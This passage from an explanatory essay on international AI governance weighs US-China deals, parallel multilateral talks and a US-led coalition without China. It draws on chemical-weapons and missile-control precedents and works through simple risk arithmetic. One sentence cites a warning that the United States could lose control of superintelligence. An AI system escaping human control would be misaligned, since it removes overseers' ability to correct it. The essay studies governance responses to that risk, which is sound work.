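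*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how societies could prepare for very rapid AI progress, gives a reason to agree early. It argues that while neither country knows which will win, both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share. The argument assumes that each government values the first share of power much more than the last, and that the winner could not break its promise to share.

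A deal between two governments might also serve only those two. They could report incidents to each other but not to Australia, or limit other countries' AI programmes while keeping their own lead. Countries with no say in the rules would have less reason to enforce them, and the two governments would need help from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to control chips.

### Both at once

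Other states could write common tests and reporting rules while the United States and China negotiate over the few dangers that worry them most. Something like this happened with chemical weapons. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks, while about 40 countries were negotiating a worldwide ban in Geneva. The worldwide treaty took effect even though the bilateral agreement never did.

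Running two sets of talks requires some common groundwork, such as a shared definition of an incident and tests that either group can use. Without it, companies could face two incompatible systems. Governments might also use one negotiation as an excuse to delay the other. But if one set of talks failed, the other could still produce an agreement, which is a considerable advantage over either of the other orders.

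The coalition could also prepare for the United States to change its position. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting treaty texts and separate modules in advance, so that governments could adopt them quickly after a crisis. The texts would need to suit the US Senate and the Chinese government as well as the states that wrote them, because drafting early would save no time if the United States and China had no reason to join.

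### An American-led group without China

The United States could instead make rules with its allies but not China. This might reduce the danger a great deal, because most frontier development is American. If American developers together created a 10 per cent risk of disaster over some period, and Chinese developers created an independent risk of 5 per cent, the total risk would be 14.5 per cent. Halving only the American risk would lower the total to just under 10 per cent, while halving only the Chinese risk would lower it to about 12 per cent.

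The result could be worse if the rules slowed American developers enough for a less careful Chinese rival to overtake them, as in Gan's model. A group that only denied China chips, without doing anything about safety, would give Chinese leaders more reason to hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States could lose a race for superintelligence, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or lose control of the technology. It also argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of such a race. Pax Silica secures supply chains without limiting what members build, so it currently looks more like an alliance for winning the race than a safety regime.

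An exclusive group can later cooperate with outsiders. The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 without the Soviet Union or China, and Russia joined in 1995. China promised in 1992 to follow the export guidelines in return for relief from American sanctions, but the United States imposed new sanctions the next year over missile-related sales to Pakistan. An AI group could make a similar offer by publishing its safety tests and giving Chinese companies that pass them access to chips or markets. American officials would then have to accept that the United States would lose part of its lead if China behaved better.
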